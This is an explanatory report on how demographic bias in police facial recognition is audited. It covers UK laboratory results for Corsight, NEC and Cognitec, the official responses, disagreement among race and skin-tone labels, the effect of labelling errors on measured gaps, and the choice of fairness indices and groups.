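The laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 images to produce enough false alerts to study, but police watchlists are much smaller. False alerts were rare enough for the laboratory to scale FPIR by simple division, by 10 for a list of 18,000 and by 100 for one of 1,800. It then applied guidance from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, that FPIR should be below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) in most live operations. For Black women, the group with the highest rate, the verdicts were:

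| Corsight threshold | FPIR with 18,000 images | Verdict | FPIR with 1,800 images | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.267% | Not equitable | 0.027% | Equitable |
| 45 | 0.502% | Not equitable | 0.051% | Equitable |
| 40 | 1.024% | Not equitable | 0.103% | Not equitable |

A shorter list reduces every group's chance of a false alert in the same proportion, so the ratio between Black women's rate and other groups' rates stays the same. The lower risk matters to people walking past a camera, but describing the change as equity confuses the overall error rate with the difference between groups. The last verdict is also very close, as the rate exceeds the limit by 0.003 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.023.

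The make-up of the watchlist can change which group has the highest rate of false alerts. Mansfield used the photograph searches to estimate NEC's false alerts for two imaginary watchlists based on arrests by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.56, Black women had the highest estimated rate with the Metropolitan list of 10,000 images, about 1 in 920. With the South Wales list of 1,000 images, White men had the highest rate, about 1 in 32,000, and the rate for Black women was below 1 in 100,000. The rate for White men is the same at a threshold of 0.58, so it probably comes from very few false matches, but the change is what one would expect from a list with more White men on it.

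The settings for finding faces in the video affected the NEC results. At a threshold of 0.60, four Black and two Asian volunteers had false alerts with the default settings. After the laboratory relaxed the settings for the London video, three Black and four Asian volunteers had false alerts. Neither result is evidence of a difference between the groups. At 0.56, 22 Black, eight Asian and three White volunteers had false alerts, a significant difference (p < 0.01). Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.6 where possible.

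### What officials did with the results

Home Office ministers learned of the bias in Cognitec's software in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the government published the findings that December.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledged that, at the setting police used, the software was more likely to return some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". It didn't give the setting, but said that the software found people who were in the database over 99% of the time. In the laboratory's test, TPIR reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, FPIR already differed significantly by sex, ethnicity and age, so "limited" seems too mild. Police run about 25,000 searches a month on roughly 19 million custody images. The test used less than a hundredth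 as many images, so FPIR at the same threshold is probably higher in police searches.

The Home Office said trained staff and an investigating officer check every possible match. It had bought new software that could run without significant differences between groups, and police had reissued their guidance. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, to investigate. The parliamentary answer confirmed that inspectors would look at whether the bias had affected anyone.

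The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier and said the ICO had asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

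The ICO was also auditing police forces, and its *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reported that Essex Police had paused live recognition before its audit because of possible accuracy and bias risks. The ICO made 107 recommendations across five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The government announced new laws and an independent watchdog on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

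The inspectors published their findings a week later. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, says they found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a result was only a lead that needed further enquiries, and some didn't make enough enquiries before acting. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. The human checks that the Home Office had cited as a safeguard against bias therefore didn't always work. Inspectors also found that staff had searched with blurred images and images containing several faces, which are much poorer than the photographs in the laboratory's tests.

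## Who assigns people to groups, and how labels differ

Every comparison between groups depends on labels recording each person's group. People can label themselves, or auditors can take labels from official records, human annotators, automatic classifiers or measurements of skin colour. These methods often give the same person different labels, so two audits that report results for "Asian" faces may have tested different kinds of people.

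### Where labels come from

Sony's FHIBE test set uses self-reported labels. For *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) collected public videos of 5,103 elected Brazilian politicians and took each politician's self-declared race from official electoral records. They warn that electoral quotas and public funding may affect what candidates declare.

Researchers who gather photographs from the web usually can't ask the people in them which group they belong to. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that three online workers judged each face in FairFace, and the majority view became its label. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018), which introduced the RFW dataset, selected Asian and Indian people by the nationality listed in a celebrity database and used Face++ software to identify Caucasian and African people. RFW labels therefore depend on listed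 nationality for two groups and on appearance for the other two.

Some researchers, including Yucer and colleagues, rely on a single annotator. One person also judged ethnicity and sex for *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a new test set for face detection. A single annotator may be more consistent than several, but with only one, researchers can't tell how often another would choose different labels.

### People who fit no category

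RFW uses four racial categories. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) uses seven: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. A Lebanese man would fit FairFace's Middle Eastern category but has no obvious category in RFW. The Fitzpatrick scale has six skin types, and the newer Monk scale has ten skin tones.

RFW excludes people from its Caucasian and African groups if Face++ didn't assign most of their photographs to one race. People whose appearance varies that much between photographs may also be harder to match. The Asian and Indian groups didn't go through this filter, so it could make software look better on the Caucasian and African groups than on those two.

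Brazil's census has a category, *parda*, with no direct equivalent in American or European lists. Diano and colleagues keep the Portuguese word because "mixed-race" implies something about ancestry, whereas *parda* depends on appearance and social perception. In the 2022 census, 45.3% of Brazilians chose *parda* and 10.2% chose Black. If an auditor merged the two, about four fifths of the group would be *parda*, so its false non-match rate (FNMR) would mostly reflect the rate for *parda* people. The one model Diano and colleagues tested identified Black and *parda* politicians about equally often in the hardest video frames, so merging them would have hidden little difference there.

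Another option is to drop categories and treat ethnicity as a matter of degree, as *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* does (Neto, Damer and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, models trained on data balanced this way consistently did better than models trained on equal numbers of people per category. That result concerns training, though, and an auditor comparing groups would still have to decide where to draw the boundaries between them.

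### How far face collections agree about race

*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) tested whether the labels White, Black, Asian and South Asian are applied consistently across four face collections. Khan and Fu trained a classifier on each collection's labels, then had all four classifiers label the same faces. The classifier trained on Racial Faces in the Wild matched 93% of that collection's own labels but only 81% of the labels in the other three. For Balanced Faces in the Wild, the figures were 90% and 72%.

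They measured agreement among the classifiers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. Khan and Fu suspected that the collections agreed about Black faces because they all contained a narrow range of them. To check, they gathered photographs of two ethnic groups from each region:

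| Region | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and South-East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the differences are large. These differences matter for audits because some of these populations have unusual error rates, as Filipino men did with Yitu's algorithm. If one collection counts Filipinos as Asian and another doesn't, the same algorithm could have a different "Asian" false match rate (FMR) on each.

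The classifiers might disagree because annotators followed different rules or because the collections contain different people. Khan and Fu favour the first explanation. They split each collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In three of the four collections, these classifiers generally agreed with one another more than classifiers from different collections did, despite having less training data. But thirds of one collection also contain similar kinds of people, so differences in the people could also explain the result.

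### Skin tone in photographs

Skin tone is hard to measure from a photograph, though it seems easier to define than race. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared skin lightness in photographs of 345 Black and White volunteers with readings from a colormeter, an instrument held against the face that measures skin colour under its own light. Across photographs from various cameras and days, the correlation was only 0.45. One person's apparent lightness typically varied by 38 or 39 points between photographs, three times the average difference between Black and White volunteers. With a single camera and a correction based on a grey background, the correlation rose to 0.92.

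The volunteers also reported their own Fitzpatrick type, which dermatologists designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Fitzpatrick type explained 48% of the variation in measured lightness, while self-reported race explained 72%. Race would probably explain less of the variation in a sample with more than two racial groups.

Poor measurements of skin tone can make race look like the cause of a difference in similarity scores. Howard and colleagues simulated scores that depended on sex, age and measured skin lightness, but not on race. They then ran a procedure 1,000 times to select the factors that best predicted the scores. When lightness came from colormeter readings, the procedure selected lightness 97% of the time and race 17%. When lightness came from uncontrolled photographs, it selected lightness 29% of the time and race almost always.

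Noisy skin ratings weaken the evidence that darker skin doesn't cause false matches among Black men, because they could have hidden a weak link. A strong link would probably still have appeared, because the researchers repeated the test with colour-corrected photographs.

People's judgements of skin tone are affected by the race of the person they are rating. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, asked 1,523 people to rate the skin of four Black and four White people in photographs. At the same measured lightness, raters judged the Black people to be about two steps darker on a ten-step scale. Raters of every race did this, and the lightness of the photographs didn't explain it. Eight faces is a very small sample, but a similar, smaller effect appeared in a larger experiment, in which 1,747 people rated their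 own skin on ten-step scales. White people chose tones about 1.2 steps lighter than Black people with the same measured lightness did.

Annotators can agree on skin tone and still share a bias. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators used the ten-step Monk scale under rules that told them to ignore race. Their ratings were identical 38.8% of the time and within one step of each other 88% of the time. In *Skin Deep* (2023), annotators agreed more about whole faces than about patches of skin, possibly because a face gives more context. If that context includes race, annotators may agree more because they share a bias.

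### What random labelling errors do

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size and have FNMRs of p_A and p_B. If a random share m of each group gets the other group's label, the measured rates are:

measured rate for A = (1 − m) × p_A + m × p_B

measured rate for B = m × p_A + (1 − m) × p_B

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

measured gap = (1 − 2m) × true gap

If the true rates are 3% and 1% and 10% of labels are wrong, the measured rates are 2.8% and 1.2%, so the measured gap is 1.6 points instead of 2. A buyer who accepts gaps below one point would also approve software with a true gap of 1.2 points, because the measured gap would be 0.96. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar relationship to train fair models with unreliable labels, adjusting the permitted gap to allow for the errors.

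A label error rate of 10% is realistic. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) estimates that about 10% of the gender labels are wrong in FACET, a widely used set of photographs of people. In *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025) found that the popular FairFace classifier matched 88% of RFW's race labels, and that their best new classifier matched 95%. If the errors were random and evenly spread over four equal groups, a true gap of 2 points between groups would be measured as about 1.7 points with the first classifier and 1.9 with the second.

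Wrong labels distort measured error rates more for small groups than for large ones. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the people tested and has an FNMR of 5%, while everyone else has an FNMR of 2%. If 5% of each group gets the wrong label, half the people labelled as members of the small group actually belong to the large one. The small group's measured FNMR falls to 3.5%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 3 percentage points to about 1.5. Intersectional groups are often small, and assigning people to them correctly requires more than one correct label. If sex and race labels are each wrong for 10% of people, independently, 19% of people end up in the wrong combination.

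When the false match rate (FMR) is measured within groups, random labelling errors also mix in pairs of people from different groups. With two equal groups, the gap between their rates is still multiplied by 1 − 2m, where m is the share of people mislabelled. But mixed pairs rarely match, so both groups' measured rates also fall, and the ratio between them may hardly change. For example, if the true rates are 400 and 200 per million, and the rate for mixed pairs is 10 per million, mislabelling 10% of people gives measured rates of about 328 and 168.

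An auditor who knows m, the share of labels that are wrong, can recover the true gap by dividing the measured one by 1 − 2m. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues prove a version for any number of groups, which requires knowing how often the labeller mistakes each group for each of the others. The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 10% of labels wrong, the standard error of the gap grows by a quarter, and with 40% wrong it becomes five times as large.

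### When errors fall on hard images

Labelling errors often aren't random. A dark or blurred photograph can be hard to match and also hard to label, so the mislabelled pairs may include an unusual number of failures. In this invented test, each group has 1,000 same-person pairs, of which 30 fail in group A and 10 in group B:

| Labels | Measured FNMR, A | Measured FNMR, B | A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
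| All correct | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 10% of each group swapped at random | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| 5 of B's failures labelled A | 3.5% | 0.5% | 3.0 |
| 15 of A's failures labelled B | 1.5% | 2.5% | −0.9 |

In the last row, fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, yet B appears worse off. Random errors could reverse the order only if more than half the labels were wrong. Whether labelling errors make A or B look worse depends on which group the labeller tends to choose for poor photographs.

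*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from lending, where American companies often can't ask applicants their race, so auditors guess it from addresses. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, which is 70% race *a*, and nobody in a poor one, which is 70% race *b*. The true gap in approval rates between the races is 40 points, but labelling everyone as their neighbourhood's majority race gives a measured gap of 100 points.

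Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, trained seven classifiers to guess the sex of people in census data, then used each one's guesses to audit the same income model. The classifiers had nearly the same accuracy, between 82.7% and 84.5%, but the measured gap between men and women ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points. The true gap was 11.5 points. Random errors would have made the measured gap smaller than the true one, but six of the seven classifiers made it larger.

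The work that Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues build on includes no equivalent test for face recognition, and they support their claim that better labels give better fairness estimates with a proof rather than an experiment. The proof assumes that, within a group, labelling errors are unrelated to recognition errors. That assumption is doubtful for their classifiers, which use embeddings from face recognition networks, because a photograph that causes errors in one such network may well cause errors in the one under audit. Combining several photographs of each person should help. They labelled sex by majority vote across each person's photographs, and more than 99.5% of the labels were correct in a check of 500 people.

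### Race or visible features

Researchers who prefer visible features argue that race describes a face poorly. Howard and colleagues note that racial categories change over time and between countries, and may not capture the range of facial features in a population. Khan and Fu add that each category covers hundreds of ethnic groups, so an audit by race can miss a problem that affects one of them. Visible features can also be more useful to engineers. Someone adjusting a camera, for example, needs to know how much light a face reflects, which the label "Black" doesn't specify.

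Khan and Fu cite an argument by Hanna and colleagues that auditors can't ignore racial categories, because how others perceive a person's race affects that person's life. On this view, self-reported race isn't always the best label. If an officer reviewing search results perceives a suspect as Black and treats them accordingly, that perception may matter more than the race the suspect chose on a census form.

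The law also uses social categories. Chen and colleagues list the groups that two American laws protect in housing and credit. Both laws cover race, colour, national origin, sex and religion, but not eyelid shape or nose width. An agency accused of racial discrimination couldn't defend itself with error rates for monolid eyes alone. Because both laws list colour separately from race, a difference in error rates between skin tones could matter legally even if there were none between races. These laws don't govern police searches, so they only illustrate how legislators define groups.

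Visible features would be a stronger alternative to race if auditors could label them more reliably, but so far they can't do this for skin colour in ordinary photographs. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues found that a scheme based on apparent skin colour often put photographs of the same person into different groups, and did so more often than their race classifier. Race and skin tone are also different attributes, so an auditor may want to record both, for example to check whether a racial gap remains among people with equally dark skin. That comparison should use skin tone measured with an instrument, because if annotators rate Black people as darker than White people with the same measured skin tone, the people they place in one skin-tone group won't have equally dark skin.

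## Rules proposed for choosing groups and reporting results

Standards bodies and researchers mostly advise auditors to choose demographic groups before the test and explain the choice, without specifying which groups to use.

### What the international standard requires

ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) requires testers to write a plan before they start. The plan must name the groups, the error rates, the measure for comparing the groups and the size of difference that matters. It must also set a target sample size and the acceptable chances of reporting a false difference and of missing a real one. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, that the plan also give the expected uncertainty and the statistical tests.

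Dividing people into finer groups increases the number of people a test needs. A tester needs about 1,140 independent pairs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between FNMRs of 4% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. If each person contributes one pair, two groups need about 2,300 people and eight need about 9,100. The British police tests had between 45 and 86 people in each of their six main groups.

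Under the standard, testers must also establish sex by self-report or DNA, and they shouldn't infer anyone's group from the face image under test. A distorting lens, for example, could change both the apparent shape of someone's eyes and their similarity score, creating a false link between eye shape and errors. *Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability* (Busch, Doersch and colleagues, 2024) repeats the standard's rule against using birthplace as a proxy for ethnicity. NIST uses birthplace this way because it lacks better records. It could follow the rule and keep its large samples by presenting its results only as differences between regions of birth.

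These rules make a test easier to check, but a vendor could still write a good plan for comparing men with women without examining results for Black women separately. The rules may also change, since ISO/IEC registered a revision in January 2025, less than four months after publishing the standard.

### Exploring and confirming

In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give broader advice on tests that report performance separately for each group. They distinguish confirmatory tests, which aim for conclusive evidence about a stated hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which don't, and they consider most well-known evaluations exploratory. A confirmatory test needs enough data on every group and has to account for anything else that affects performance, such as lighting, so it is most feasible with a few important groups.

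They also recommend reporting results for intersectional groups as well as for single attributes. In a small test, this conflicts with keeping the number of groups low. One solution is to explore many groups first, then run a confirmatory test on the few that appear to have the worst results. For the exploratory step, Barocas and colleagues suggest decision trees, which repeatedly split people by whichever attribute best separates good results from bad. They warn that such searches can mislead by fitting chance patterns.

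The second test needs to use people who weren't in the first. The British tests of other products reused the same volunteers, so NIST's 2019 search test better supports the finding that Black women had a high false positive rate with Cognitec's software.

### The main indices

A summary index turns many group rates into one number. In this table, α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user gives to differences in false matches:

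| Index | Formula | Value if all groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-to-best ratio | highest rate ÷ lowest rate | 1 |
| Worst-to-mean ratio | highest rate ÷ mean of the group rates | 1 |
| Inequity Rate | (FMR ratio)^α × (FNMR ratio)^(1 − α) | 1 |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) | 1 − (α × FMR gap + (1 − α) × FNMR gap) | 1 |
| GARBE | α × G for FMR + (1 − α) × G for FNMR | 0 |

G is the Gini coefficient with a correction for the number of groups, n:

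G = n ÷ (n − 1) × (sum of |rate of i − rate of j| over all i and j) ÷ (2 × n² × mean rate)

*Fairness in Biometrics* (de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2020) proposed the first of these measures, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR). Because FMR is usually far smaller than FNMR, differences in FMR have little effect on the score. If two groups have FMRs of 0.1% and 0.001%, and FNMRs of 2% and 1%, the FDR with α at 0.5 is 0.9945, close to the perfect score of 1. The hundredfold difference in false matches lowers the score only a tenth as much as the twofold difference in false non-matches.

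NIST scientists proposed the Inequity Rate, which avoids this problem by using ratios. But it has no upper limit and is undefined if any group has no errors. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* points out that error rates of zero become more likely as auditors add intersectional groups. It introduces GARBE, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability, which runs from 0 to 1 and still works when some groups have no errors.

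GARBE, an index of equality, can favour inaccurate software. In *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, Vemury and Howard (2022) therefore consider it together with accuracy and discard any algorithm if another is better on both. This cut 127 algorithms to nine. The GARBE values came from eight combinations of race and sex, so grouping people differently might have produced a different shortlist.

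No index is generally accepted. Biometric Update reported in 2022 that NIST found none perfectly suited to its results and favoured the highest rate divided by the geometric mean. ISO/IEC includes both this ratio and the Gini coefficient for comparing more than two groups, and covers combined measures in a non-binding annex.

### Choices within a summary

Monnier and colleagues call these formulas meta-metrics because they summarise rates that are themselves measurements. They divide the calculation into three steps:

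1. Comparison. The auditor compares each group either with every other group or with the average, using differences or ratios.
2. Weighting, which is optional. The auditor makes some comparisons count more than others.
3. Aggregation. The auditor combines the comparisons, for example by adding them, taking the largest or counting how many exceed a limit.

Giving large groups more weight reduces noise, while giving small groups more weight makes it harder to overlook people who are few in number.

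Monnier and colleagues made up four sets of rates for four groups to show how much these choices matter. Each set had a lowest rate of 10% and a highest of 90%, so the largest gap was the same in all four. In one set, three groups had the same rate and the fourth was far from them. In another, the rates were evenly spaced. Four other meta-metrics ranked the sets in four different orders. In their test on census data, one model was the fairest by its largest gap but the most biased by every measure that counted gaps above a limit.

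They advise auditors to decide which pattern of inequality would be most harmful, then choose a formula that penalises it. Where errors could put people in prison, they suggest calculating the share of pairwise gaps that exceed a high limit. This measure poorly fits the harm they describe, in which one group bears a much higher risk than the rest. If one group among n is far from all the others, it accounts for 2/n of the pairwise gaps, which is half with four groups but a tenth with 20. An auditor could therefore improve this score, but not the largest gap, by adding groups.

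### One test with three groups and with six

In the British test of Corsight's live recognition software at a threshold of 40, these were the false positive identification rates (FPIR):

| Ethnicity | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.27% (98 people) | 4.34% (53) | 2.00% (45) |
| Black | 6.98% (111) | 10.24% (60) | 3.14% (51) |
| White | 0.30% (168) | 0.24% (82) | 0.35% (86) |

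With three ethnic groups, the worst-to-best ratio is 6.98 ÷ 0.30, or about 23. The mean of the three rates is 3.52%, so the worst-to-mean ratio is 1.98. With six groups, the worst-to-best ratio is 10.24 ÷ 0.24, or about 43, and the mean is 3.39%, so the worst-to-mean ratio is 3.03. Other summaries of the same results don't all move in the same direction:

| Summary | Three groups | Six groups |
|---|---|---|
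| Gap (percentage points) | 6.68 | 10.00 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 23 | 43 |
| Worst-to-mean ratio | 1.98 | 3.03 |
| Worst rate over geometric mean | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| FDR, with α at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gini coefficient, uncorrected | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Gini coefficient, corrected | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Share of pairwise gaps above two points | 100% | 67% |

The FDR here uses gaps in FPIR and TPIR, the equivalent rates for searches. The software looks less fair with six groups by most of these measures, but very slightly fairer by the corrected Gini coefficient and much fairer by the share of large gaps.

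The worst-to-best ratio and the FDR depend only on the highest and lowest rates, so adding groups leaves them unchanged only if the new groups' rates fall between the existing extremes. Busch and colleagues, writing about image quality scores, leave out this condition when they say that the number of groups doesn't affect a measure of this kind.

The worst-to-mean ratio can't exceed the number of groups, and it equals that number when one group has all the errors. A ratio of 3.03 is therefore impossible with three groups. The ratio also changes when an auditor splits groups other than the one being examined. If the laboratory had split only White people by sex, the ratio would have risen from 1.98 to 2.58, with no change in the rate for Black people.

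The uncorrected Gini coefficient for n groups has a maximum of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.67 for three groups and 0.83 for six. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) explains that multiplying the coefficient by n/(n − 1) corrects a downward bias when there are few groups. The correction raises the maximum to 1 for any number of groups, but splitting a group near the average can still lower the corrected coefficient.

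An index that can be calculated when some groups have no errors is not necessarily reliable. At a threshold of 55, three of the six groups in the Corsight test had no false alerts, so the worst-to-best ratio is undefined. The corrected Gini coefficient can still be calculated, and at about 0.80 it is worse than at a threshold of 40. But one woman accounted for five of the seven alerts, so the coefficient mostly reflects her results.

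### Stable numbers or visible harm

Merging groups gives steadier numbers but can hide people for whom the software works badly. The rate of 6.98% for Black people is more than twice the rate for Black men and well below the rate for Black women. Reporting only the three ethnic groups would also hide the fact that Asian women had a higher rate than Black men.

The worst-to-best ratio is much less stable for the six groups than for the three ethnic groups. White women's rate of 0.24% corresponds to about two false alerts in roughly 820 walks past the cameras. One fewer alert would have raised the six-group ratio from 43 to about 84. One more would have given White men the lowest rate and reduced the ratio to about 29. For the three ethnic groups, the ratio would have stayed between about 20 and 29 with one more or one fewer alert among White people.

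Reporting both partitions, with the number of people and an interval for every group, avoids having to choose one. Black women's FPIR has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 15%. White women's runs from about 0.03% to 0.9%, assuming that the two alerts were independent. The intervals are far apart, which is strong evidence that Black women have the higher rate. How many times higher is very uncertain, and reporting only the ratio of 43 would hide that uncertainty.

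An auditor can report a single score alongside the full table, provided the plan fixes the score's formula in advance. This addresses the objection that buyers can't work with dozens of rates and intervals. Monnier and colleagues accept that tasks such as choosing between models often need a single score.

Another objection is that more partitions give people more chances to find the result they want. For example, a vendor could quote the partition with the smallest gap, while a campaigner could quote the one with the largest. If the plan names one main partition and labels the rest exploratory, readers can at least see when someone has quoted an exploratory one. The intervals also need to account for the number of comparisons.

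Naming groups in advance can mean missing a problem that nobody expected. NIST found the very high false match rate among Somali men by breaking results down by country, and a plan limited to the usual racial categories would have missed it. This is a reason to keep an exploratory stage, though its findings would still need to be confirmed. It also matters who names the groups, because a regulator or buyer has less reason than a vendor to choose groups that make the results look good.

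### Choosing groups by who bears the harm

Barocas and colleagues report that many well-known evaluations focus on groups that are already disadvantaged, because errors can add to existing injustices. An audit should also use the error rate that measures the harm it is studying. When face recognition controls entry to a workplace, the employer may lose property because of a false match, while a false non-match keeps an employee from their job. An auditor worried about employees should compare the false non-match rate (FNMR) across the groups who work there.

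With live police cameras, the main risk to passers-by is a false alert, and the number of alerts matters as well as the ratio between groups. Suppose 3,000 Black women and 40,000 White men pass a camera with Corsight's threshold at 40 and a watchlist of 1,800 images. Dividing the measured rates by 100 to allow for the shorter list, we would expect about three false alerts among the Black women and one or two among the White men.

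Choosing groups by their risk of harm depends on the auditor's idea of who is at risk, which may be wrong. On Sony's test set, three models had their highest false non-match rate (FNMR) on people with the lightest skin, a group that an auditor worried about racial discrimination might not have examined separately. Risk of harm is therefore more useful for deciding which groups need large samples than for deciding which groups to leave out.

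Barocas and colleagues warn that enlarging samples by recruiting more members of disadvantaged groups also places an extra burden on them, and that some may not want the evaluation at all. Paying volunteers and asking for their consent meets part of this objection, but it doesn't help people who oppose the system itself. Barocas and colleagues note that people may see face recognition as a threat whether it works well or badly.
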